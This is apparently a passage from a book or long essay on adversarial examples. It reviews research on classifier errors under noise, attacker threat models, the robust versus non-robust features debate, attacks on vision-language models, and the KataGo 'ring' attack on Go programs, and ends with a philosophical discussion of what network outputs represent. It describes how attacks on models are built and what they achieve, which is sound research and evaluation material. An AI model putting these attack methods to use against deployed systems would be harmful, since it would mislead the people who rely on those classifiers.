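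A simple network shows how a classifier can be nearly perfect on random points even when many of its weights are wrong. The network multiplies the square of each coordinate (after a rotation) by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the point as "inner" if the total is below 1. It makes no errors if every weight lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. With unlimited training data, the network learned such weights. With a million training points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but well over half of its 500 weights were outside that range. On a typical point, the weights that are too high and those that are too low cancel out, but an attacker looks for a point whose large coordinates are multiplied by the bad weights.

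The limit does not make adversarial examples inevitable, because it does not apply to a classifier with no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a nearly perfect classifier for the two spheres, even under attack, from a modest amount of data.

Photographs also differ from spheres in their geometry. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies 6.59 away from them on average. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, so the geometry of the digits allows a much more resistant network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

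A supplier can still argue, more narrowly, that nobody would meet such an error without searching for it. This defence relies on how rare the errors are, not on where they lie. How rare they are depends on which group of inputs we count them over, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem.

### Errors in random noise

Some of a classifier's errors on photographs occur without anyone searching for them. For example, classifiers make more mistakes when random noise makes a picture grainy. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) connect these mistakes to the ones that attackers find.

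Suppose we make many copies of a photograph and add a random number to each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share μ of the copies get the wrong label. If the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat near the photograph, the distance d from the original to the nearest error is

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is σ√n = 5.54 away, because small changes to 3,072 values add up. An attack can therefore succeed with a change less than a twentieth the size of the noise. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of 0.23 alters each pixel value by about 0.004, or roughly one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

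The boundaries of real networks are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to what the formula predicted.

The formula gives only a rough estimate for a single picture. In one test, the network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. One MNIST network was also an exception, since training it against attacks made it resist small changes without making it any better at noisy digits.

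For most of these networks, then, the errors in noise are enough to explain the nearby errors. Many jobs involve grainy photographs, such as those taken at night or with a cheap camera. Errors in noise count against a classifier meant for these jobs, and reducing those errors will usually push the nearest errors further away as well. A supplier could still exclude the heaviest noise, such as σ = 0.1, which typically changes a pixel value by about 25 steps out of 255, enough for anyone to notice.

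If a supplier excludes deliberate attacks, the standard still covers hard-to-see changes that happen without an attacker, such as file compression. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy pictures, and it labelled 57% of very noisy test pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 10% on versions of the same pictures saved as compressed JPEG files. The network labelled one picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" with 52% confidence afterward, although people can hardly tell the two versions apart.

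Training a classifier to resist attacks does not guarantee that it will handle other changes to an image. On pictures with very low contrast, a CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks was right 55.3% of the time, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary one. A buyer who expects fog should ask for accuracy in fog, because worst-case accuracy at 8/255 does not measure it.

### What an attacker can realistically send

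Whether a standard should cover attacks depends on who would want to attack and what inputs they could send. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by how much freedom they have in choosing those inputs.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given picture with changes that nobody can detect | The situation that small perturbation budgets were meant to imitate |
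| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that must get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that seems normal to a person | An advertisement with hidden commands for a voice assistant |
| Anything with the required content or function | Malware, which must still do its damage |
| Anything at all | Commands to a voice assistant when nobody is there to hear them |

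"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" argues that many papers on defences cite security as their motive but never describe an attacker who would have to make undetectable changes. People who stream copyrighted boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers accept the result. A copyright filter could have excellent worst-case accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel and still miss nearly every stream.

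They also advise checking whether the attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal. For the stop-sign detector, this suggests that the standard should cover stickers before pixel changes. Anyone can put a sticker on a sign, but changing individual pixel values would require access to the car's computer, and someone with that access could probably interfere with the brakes directly.

If attackers produce their images before the classifier is trained, the defender can train on a sample of them and treat the attack as one more distribution to learn. But if attackers can study the finished classifier and adapt to it, there is no fixed distribution to sample. A specification for resistance to attack therefore has to define what attackers may change and how much they may learn about the classifier, because testing on past attacks does not show how well the classifier will do against the next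 one.

### How common attacks must be to matter

Suppose a share q of the inputs are attacks and the rest come from the training distribution. The expected error rate is then

(1 − q) × clean error + q × error under attack

The table compares two CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench. The ordinary network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a worst-case accuracy of 0%, while the best defended network has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% worst-case accuracy.

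| Share of inputs attacked | Ordinary network's errors | Defended network's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 14.7% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 52.6% | 16.3% |

The defended network does better once q exceeds

loss of clean accuracy / (loss of clean accuracy + gain in worst-case accuracy)

which is 1.10 / (1.10 + 73.71), or about 1.5%. The figure of 7% given earlier was higher because the rival there was the best ordinary network, against which the defended one gives up 5.82 points of clean accuracy instead of 1.10.

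These thresholds treat all errors as equally bad. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as any other, the threshold of 1.5% falls to about 0.15%. The thresholds also assume that attackers know the network well and stay within 8/255, so a buyer can't use them to predict what would happen with stickers. The value of q can also change over time, since attackers who find a weakness tend to come back. A buyer should therefore try several values of q, including one for the month after someone publishes an attack.

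The trade-off is less favourable on ImageNet. Reznik and colleagues list four defended networks with clean accuracies of 71.0% to 79.7% on a sample of 1,000 images, and worst-case accuracies of 42.2% to 62.3% under perturbations of up to 4/255. Swin-L is the best on both measures. If more than about 8% of inputs were attacked, it would be more accurate overall than an ordinary network with, say, 85% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack.

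So even the best defended image classifiers of 2026 fail on a substantial share of slightly altered photographs. They also remain confident about pictures that look like nothing recognizable. Salvatore and colleagues collected images that CIFAR-10 networks labeled with over 90% confidence, and measured in how many independent ways these images varied. The images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible ways for an ordinary network and in about 250 for the most resistant networks, compared with only 10 or so for real photographs.

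Large multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures, can also classify images, and attackers can mislead them too. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used projected gradient descent to alter pictures shown to two openly available models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision. Both answered questions less accurately after the attack. Llama was less accurate than LLaVA on unaltered pictures, but its accuracy fell less under attack. These results suggest that we cannot infer a model's resistance to attack from its ordinary test scores. They do not show how vulnerable the leading models of 2026 are, because those models are far more capable than either of the two tested.

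### Legal moves that beat the strongest Go programs

The board game Go is a cleaner test of the same point. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. The rules determine who has won, so nobody can blame a program's defeat on a doubtful label or the limits of human eyesight.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then looks ahead. Search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program considers before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than any person.

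The attackers trained a second program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program had access to the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not to the network's weights. During a game, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first successful trick got KataGo to pass too early. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules that KataGo had trained with. This won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The team then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the trick failed in all 1,000 test games.

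They repeated the training against the corrected version and found a more serious attack. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits, the original KataGo lost 97% of its games to this attack. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

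The attacking program loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the ring trick from its games and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time. The expert also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

Positions with such rings were rare in KataGo's games against itself, so they were improbable under its training distribution. But they are legal, and KataGo's task is to respond to whatever legal moves its opponents make, even opponents who play differently than it does. The argument for excusing errors outside the training distribution is therefore especially weak here.

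*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three defences. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, which starts a small share of training games from ring positions. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, in which each side learned to beat the other's latest version. For the third, they built a new program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

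| Defence | New attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same version | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
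| The same version | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The developer's defensive training stopped the original attack completely, and more search made some of the new attacks much less effective. But what the programs learned about one kind of ring did not carry over reliably to others, even though people find the differences slight and can easily deal with every kind. In the "gift", a new weakness, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from taking a stone back.

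KataGo is clearly strong in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), but he had a two-stone head start. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea’s top Go player Shin Jin-seo becomes first pro* values this head start at about 18 points and adds that professionals had never beaten KataGo before, even with two extra stones. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that Shin, before the match, called it impossible to beat such a program on even terms. He won the deciding game by patiently securing territory, not with a ring, so the match is no evidence that the newer versions have overcome the weakness.

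The versions of KataGo that Wang, Tseng and their colleagues tested had a reliability gap. They did the intended task better than any person, but blundered far more often in one family of legal positions than KataGo's record against professionals would suggest. How much this matters depends on how KataGo is used. People who analyse their own games with it will seldom meet a ring, but someone who enters it in an open tournament has to expect opponents who have learned to exploit this weakness.

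## Find out what the network learned

KataGo's losses to the ring attack show that a program can fail on inputs its task plainly covers, but they don't show how training left that weakness. With image classifiers, how we judge an error depends partly on its cause. To call an error a task mismatch, we need evidence that the network learned something that helps predict the labels but isn't what people had in mind. The error could instead come from a flaw in the fit, an accident of one network's weights that doesn't help predict the labels.

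In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Davis (2024) asks whether gradient descent, the usual training method, was "too smart" or "too dumb". If it was too dumb, the network is like a hastily written program that passes its tests and has bugs everywhere else. Attacks on one network often work on others, which is a clue against this view because several hasty programs would be unlikely to share a bug. But a reader replied that people who solve the same programming puzzle often write the same bug. Better evidence comes from training new networks on pictures in which only the attack's changes match the labels.

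### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. They rescale each feature so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish:

- *Useful features*, for which E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero. E is the average over the training distribution, so the feature tends to have the same sign as the label.
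- *Robust features*, for which E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero. The minimum is over every change δ within the perturbation budget, so the feature still predicts the label after the most damaging change.
- *Useful, non-robust features*, which meet the condition for usefulness but not the condition for robustness, even with γ = 0.

Suppose that every photograph of a ship (+1) is 0.2 brighter than average and every photograph of a truck (−1) is 0.2 darker. Dividing each photograph's difference from the average by 0.2 gives a feature that always equals the label, so its usefulness is 1. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or 0.031, can reduce its usefulness only to 0.84.

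Suppose that ships also have a faint chequerboard pattern, 0.01 brighter on the white squares and 0.01 darker on the black ones, and that trucks have the reverse. This feature also has a usefulness of 1, but the same attack changes that to −2.1, so the feature now predicts the wrong label. The ordinary training objective doesn't favour brightness over the chequerboard, because both predict the labels perfectly.

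### Training on pictures whose labels look wrong

To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They chose a new label for each training picture and altered the picture until the network gave that label. The total change, measured as the square root of the summed squares, was at most 0.5. Spread evenly, that is about two brightness steps out of 255 per pixel value.
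3. They stored each altered picture with its new label. To a person, the collection seems full of mistakes, such as cats labelled "deer".
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with the correct labels.

They chose the new labels in two ways, at random or by always moving to the next label in the list, so that every cat became "deer" and every deer became "dog". They repeated the experiment on ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad groups.

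| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next label in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| None (guessing) | 10% | 11% |

The new network had never seen a cat labelled "cat" except by chance, yet it recognised normal cats far more often than guessing would. It must have learned to do this from the small changes. Those changes therefore carry information that also helps to classify unaltered photographs, which they would not do if they were just an accident of the first network's weights.

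The lower figure of 43.7% is better evidence than the one from random labels, because with random labels an attack can leak a little of a visible feature into the picture. In an example from *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels make the feature useless at first, but if every attack moves it by 0.1 towards the new label, a network can learn from that small shift. Such leaks may matter, since random labels still gave 25.2% accuracy when Ilyas and colleagues used an attack-resistant network in step 1.

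Leaks cannot explain the result for the next label in the list, because the visible features there strongly indicate the wrong label, and a network that relied on them would call normal cats "deer". The new network gave the correct label for 43.7% of the test pictures and the next label for only 16.2%. When step 1 used a resistant network, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%, so the new network in that case had learned mostly from visible features.

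### Removing the non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, making training pictures without non-robust features. For each training picture, they picked another picture at random and adjusted its pixels until the last internal layer of a network trained to resist attacks responded to both pictures in the same way. They then gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. Patterns that the resistant network doesn't use should then no longer predict the label.

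As a control, they made a second collection in the same way with an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on both collections without any defence.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy, total change 0.25 | Worst-case accuracy, total change 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the originals | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Against attacks, on the originals | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
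| Ordinary, on pictures made with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on pictures made with the resistant network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

Changing only the pictures gave an ordinarily trained network some resistance, so the training data must affect how vulnerable a network is. But much of the resistance was lost in the transfer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked such a network with the stronger series of attacks that RobustBench uses, and its worst-case accuracy was 12.37% at 4/255. They concluded that the supposedly robust features aren't robust, and that the data cannot be the only source of the weakness.

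Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found an even larger loss at 8/255, from 61.6% for the resistant network to 2.0% for one trained on pictures made with it. They offer a different explanation, that non-robust features apparently returned during training. When they used the second network to make another collection of pictures, these looked like the ones made with an ordinary network, with nothing visible of the labelled object. Editing the training pictures does not seem enough to force a network to use particular patterns, because the network can build the visible ones out of many fragile ones. The removal experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the wrong-label experiment.

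### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that not every adversarial example contains useful features. The standard attack on a network lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label. Nakkiran added a second aim, that ten other networks with the same design but different random starting weights should still give the correct label. The search minimised

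L(f, x, wrong label) + average of L(fᵢ, x, correct label)

where L is the loss, f the network under attack and fᵢ the ten others. Nakkiran then repeated the next-label experiment with both attacks at a budget of 8/255.

| Result | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked network gives the chosen wrong label | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| A newly trained network gives it too | 52.1% | 0.8% |
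| A network trained on the altered pictures labels normal ones correctly | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network gives the next label in the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's pictures fool one network and almost no others, and a network trained on them learns only to give the visible content the wrong names. Crawford and colleagues confirmed the contrast in their own version, where accuracy fell from 33.4% to 7.8%. In Nakkiran's run, even the standard attack produced a network that classified by visible content more often than by non-robust features, the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. How much a network relies on non-robust features rather than visible content therefore depends on the details of the attack, though the 23.7% in Nakkiran's run with the standard attack is still far more than visible content could explain.

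A second example shows how a flaw in the fit can arise without any fragile pattern in the data. Nakkiran made all-white and all-black pictures with slight noise and gave 10% of them the wrong label. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple brightness rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a network trained until it had memorised 99.9% of 10,000 labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. The weakness came from fitting the wrong labels, and the network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data.

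Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing every bug would not remove the problem. They had never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs. They also thought Nakkiran's result supported their theory. In the original paper, the network designs that learned most from the altered pictures were also the ones the same attacks fooled most often. Nakkiran's attacks fit this trend because they do not transfer to other networks, and networks do not learn from the pictures they alter.

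The reply is convincing, but it defends a more modest claim than the title's "not bugs". Nakkiran also objects that Engstrom and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because for every robust feature you can define a fragile one that agrees with it on all the data. They accept that the definition needs work and rely on the experiments instead. If an attack had reversed only a worthless addition to a robust feature, a network trained on the next-label pictures would have learned the wrong names.

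### Sorting single errors

The wrong-label experiment tests a collection of attacks, but someone investigating an accident has only one picture. Crawford and colleagues therefore devised a score for individual adversarial examples. They train four more networks in the same way as the attacked one, but from different random starting weights, and measure how much the attack changes their average output. They divide this change by the typical difference in average output between unaltered pictures with the two labels concerned. A score near 1 means the four networks respond as if the object had changed. A score near 0 means the attack works only on the original network, and Crawford and colleagues call such an example an adversarial bug.

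The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with scores below 0.10. Sharpness-aware training, in the third column, looks for weights that keep the loss low even when the weights change slightly.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Training against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
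| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, almost every successful attack on the ordinary network changed something that the other networks also use. The ordinary network may still have bugs near those pictures, because the attack continues until it has used its budget and may pass a bug on the way to a stronger, shared pattern.

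Sharpness-aware training removed many of the bugs but left the useful patterns as fragile as before. Manipulating those patterns took an average change of 0.013 per pixel value with or without sharpness-aware training, compared with 0.051 in the network trained against attacks. This suggests that the bugs and the fragility of the useful patterns are separate weaknesses that need different fixes.

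A quicker check is to apply small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to attacked pictures. When Crawford and colleagues did this, the network kept the wrong label on 95.1% of pictures from a standard attack, but returned to the correct label on 85.7% of pictures from attacks designed not to transfer. The check works only if the network's training included such variations.

Both tests assume that whatever several networks share must come from the data. But networks with the same design and training pictures could also share a flaw. One candidate is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it can keep separate. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet labels from only 512 numbers. As *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains, the features overlap, so the reading for each includes a little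 of every other active feature. Few features are active at once in a natural picture, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally. If 100 unrelated features each overlap with "truck" by 0.05, raising each by 0.2 adds 1.0 to the reading for "truck".

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments, on toy models and ResNet-18, which suggest that this interference is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Such an error would not be a task mismatch, because training did not reward the overlap itself. It might still transfer if similar networks pack their features together in similar ways. Transfer is therefore good evidence that an error is not an accident of one network's weights, but weaker evidence that the network learned something useful.

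### Whether the patterns help in other kinds of learning

Li and colleagues argue that a pattern is truly useful only if it helps in several kinds of learning. They tested three methods that train without labels. One learns to match two versions of the same picture, another to fill in hidden patches, and the third to remove noise. They then trained a simple final layer with labels to measure how much the network had learned about the categories.

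They trained these networks on pictures made to contain only the robust or only the non-robust features of a network trained with labels, then divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy with normal pictures. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was at least 0.791 for robust features with every method. For non-robust features it fell as low as 0.307, compared with 0.823 in the original experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, which trained with labels. When the non-robust features came from the picture-matching method, another network that learned by matching pictures reached 60% accuracy with them, but one that learned from labels reached only 19%. Attacks also transferred well between different designs trained with labels, but poorly between different kinds of learning.

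Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts, not real features. Their results show that these patterns are much narrower than the ones people use, but not that the patterns fail to predict labels. Training a network to fill in missing patches does little to reward a faint pattern that is useful only for separating ships from trucks. If training with labels rewarded the pattern, that is enough to call the error a task mismatch, whether the pattern exists in the world or only results from how people collected the pictures. A pattern that helps only with the training task is, if anything, a clearer case of task mismatch than one that helps with everything.

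### Medical scans and unaltered photographs

Non-robust features matter even without an attack. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the wrong-label experiment on five collections of small medical images. Networks trained only on altered pictures reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. The experiment used random labels, so leaks of visible features may account for part of this accuracy.

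Mouton and colleagues also trained networks to resist attacks, to discourage the use of non-robust features. This lowered accuracy on tissue slides from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% on versions of the slides with noise, blur, compression and similar damage. A laboratory that always uses the same good scanner may therefore want a network that uses non-robust features, while one that receives slides from many sources has reason to avoid them. They add that doctors may find it hard to justify a diagnosis based on a pattern that nobody can interpret.

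*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such patterns also cause errors on ordinary photographs. Of 50,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures, an ordinary network mislabelled 2,140 (4.3%) that a resistant one labelled correctly. Filtering out the finest detail corrected 31.8% of these errors (about 680), but it also made the ordinary network mislabel 14.9% of the 33,071 pictures that both networks had labelled correctly (about 4,900).

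Some of the recovery would occur with any two classifiers. When one network gets pictures wrong that another gets right, many of the errors will be narrow ones, and almost any small change will correct some of them. This may also explain why trimming 2% from the edges corrected about a third of the errors but introduced a similar number of new ones. When Zhang and colleagues moved the fine detail of a mislabelled picture onto another picture, the network gave the second picture the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. So the cause is not a pattern that misleads the network wherever it appears, as the chequerboard in the invented example would.

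### The pictures a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues look for the cause in the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a label. To sample this set, they start from a picture in which every pixel value is random. They follow the gradient to raise the network's confidence in, say, "cat", keep all values within the valid brightness range, and stop when confidence passes 90%. They repeat this from many starting pictures and measure how the results vary:

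d = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

Each λ is the variance of the pictures in one independent direction. If there are three directions with equal variance, d is 3. If one of them has ten times the variance of each of the others, d is 1.4.

This formula gave the figures mentioned earlier, about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for real photographs. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring pictures, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the formula gave over 130,000 out of 150,528 for the network and about 20 for real photographs.

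Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. The pictures it matched to "a photo of a bedroom" varied along more than 135,000 dimensions, but so did those it matched to a string of meaningless letters, and all of them looked like static. The high dimension therefore has little to do with what the model learned about bedrooms. The result also doesn't cover actual photographs of bedrooms, because the researchers searched for pictures with a match score of 0.6, and natural photographs reach only about 0.3 for a simple description.

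Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the sets had lower dimensions in networks with higher worst-case accuracy. In a network with 43% worst-case accuracy, the dimension was between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the category, and the samples looked like noise. In one with 71%, it was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and people could recognise some of the samples. Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks are vulnerable because these sets fill so much of the space that every picture is close to all of them. In their simplified geometrical model, the squared distance from a random picture to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rises from very low to the maximum.

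The two correlated measurements are less independent than they seem. Each search starts from random noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If the network accepts a picture after a tiny change, the final pictures keep nearly all of that variation. Salvatore and colleagues found that the distance moved shrinks towards zero as the dimension rises. A dimension of 3,060 therefore largely means that almost any random noise is close to something the network accepts. This is itself a kind of adversarial vulnerability, so we should expect it to go with low worst-case accuracy whether or not dimension is the cause.

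The comparison with people is also uneven. The network's set includes every image it classifies as a cat, while the human set includes only natural photographs, even though people also recognise cats in grainy, faded and slightly altered pictures. People tolerate a small change in any direction, so their set also extends in all 3,072 directions, and the two sets differ in how far they extend.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of pictures matters. Suppose we mix ImageNet-sized cat photographs at 30% strength with 70% static. Most people could probably still recognise the cats. If each pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.25 across the original photographs, the dimension rises from 20 to about 1,350. That is still about 100 times lower than the network's figure, so a real difference probably remains, as we would expect, since people do not see cats in pure static. But the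 published gap of nearly four orders of magnitude comes from comparing two sets that were chosen differently.

The study also doesn't show whether the network learned a useful pattern or has a flaw in its fit. Salvatore and colleagues argue, against Ilyas and colleagues, that resistant networks shrink the whole set of accepted inputs instead of just ignoring certain features. But a network that relies on faint useful patterns would also accept static that contains them, so both explanations predict a very large set.

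### From the cause to the verdict

Suppose someone changes each pixel value in a photograph of a ship by at most 8/255. Everyone still sees a ship, but the network classifies it as a truck. The specification is that the network's label should match what people see.

| What the tests find | Likely cause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained networks also answer "truck", and training on such pictures improves accuracy on normal ones | A useful pattern that people do not use | Task mismatch |
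| Other networks answer "ship", and so does this one after a slight crop | An accident of this network's weights | Reliability gap |
| Many unrelated features, each slightly raised, add up to "truck" | Overlap between features | Reliability gap |
| The network also labels static "truck" with high confidence | Not settled | Misplaced confidence on static, but no verdict on the ship |

If the specification also requires a certain worst-case accuracy at 8/255 and the network falls short, the error is part of a malfunction whatever its cause. The repair depends on the cause. Sharpness-aware training reduces the number of bugs, but a supplier has to train against attacks, or change what training rewards, to stop a network from using fragile patterns that predict the labels.

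Without tests on the particular picture, task mismatch is the better first guess for an undefended network under a standard attack at 8/255, because Crawford and colleagues found that nearly all such attacks alter patterns that other networks also use. The guess is less safe for a network trained against attacks, where more than a third of the successful attacks at that limit exploited bugs.

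## Ask whether the network is right about something else

Suppose a network has learned a pattern that goes with pandas, rather than what people mean by "panda", and an attacker replaces that pattern in a picture with the one that goes with gibbons. The network's answer changes to match. One could argue that this is not an error, because the network correctly identified the property it tracks and people were mistaken about which property that was. Whether this defence works depends on what the network's answer is about, and philosophers have long disputed what makes any state, in a brain or a machine, about one thing rather than another.

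### The property a stop-sign detector tracks

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a network called StopSignDetector, which blinks a light when it detects a stop sign. Its makers trained it on two piles of photographs, the first with stop signs and the second without. Nobody can put into words what the network responds to, but it is presumably a very complicated relation among the pixel values, which Cappelen and Dever call S. The training shows only that most photographs in the first pile have S and most in the second lack it.

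Someone then sticks a few bits of coloured tape on a stop sign, and the light stays off. Cappelen and Dever say that calling this a misclassification "isn't really right", because the device made a mistake only if it was detecting stop signs. If it was detecting S, then the tape removed S, the light correctly stayed off, and the attack has revealed what the device was tracking all along. They add that two networks trained on the same pictures can sort new ones differently, so each must have its own S. The two properties could even be radically different and merely coincide on the pictures tested so far.

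But they do not hold this view themselves. The passage is part of their argument against a position they doubt, which treats the blinking light as evidence of a stop sign regardless of what the light means. They object that this position requires the device to detect stop signs reliably, and attacks suggest that it reliably detects only S. They call the objection inconclusive. On their own theory, the meaning of an output depends on factors outside the network, such as its causal history, and inspecting the internal calculations cannot reveal it. The light could therefore mean "stop sign" and still fail to blink at one.

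They also underestimate the training when they call the match between S and stop signs a coincidence. If the detector is right about 99% of its test pictures, we have good reason to expect S and stop signs to go together in other pictures of the same kind, but not in pictures someone has deliberately made to separate them.

### Horse, or cow at night

Suppose a state of a brain or a network occurs when a horse is in view, and occasionally when a cow is in view at night. Most people would say that the state means "horse" and is mistaken about the cow. But if a state means whatever causes it, this one means "horse or cow at night" and is right about the cow too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that, under this simple causal theory, any apparent error counts as correct because it occurred. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this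 the disjunction problem, because each apparent error adds another "or" to the meaning.

The defence of the network works the same way. It replaces "panda" with "panda, unless someone has changed the pixels in a certain way", so the network's output no longer counts as a mistake.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that correlations cannot solve the problem, although machine-learning researchers often rely on them to say what a network represents. A state that correlates with horses also correlates with the light that horses reflect and with the errors that poor light causes. Saying that the state means whatever causes it in good conditions, such as daylight, leaves open what makes conditions good, and an attacked photograph can be as sharp and well lit as any other.

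### What the frog's signal is for

According to teleological theories of content, what a state represents depends on its function. Hearts exist because they pump blood, so pumping is a heart's function even when the heart has stopped. In the same way, a state can have the function of indicating horses, or of helping an animal deal with them, even when a cow triggers it.

The usual example is a frog, which darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Suppose an experimenter flicks a pellet past it and the frog snaps. On Ruth Millikan's theory, the frog's visual signal means whatever it must correspond to for the snapping to do what evolution selected it for, which is to feed the frog. The signal therefore means "frog food", which is false of the pellet. Yet no part of the frog malfunctioned, since its eyes and tongue worked just as they do when it catches a fly. If Millikan is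 right, a state of a network could likewise misrepresent a picture without any part of the network malfunctioning.

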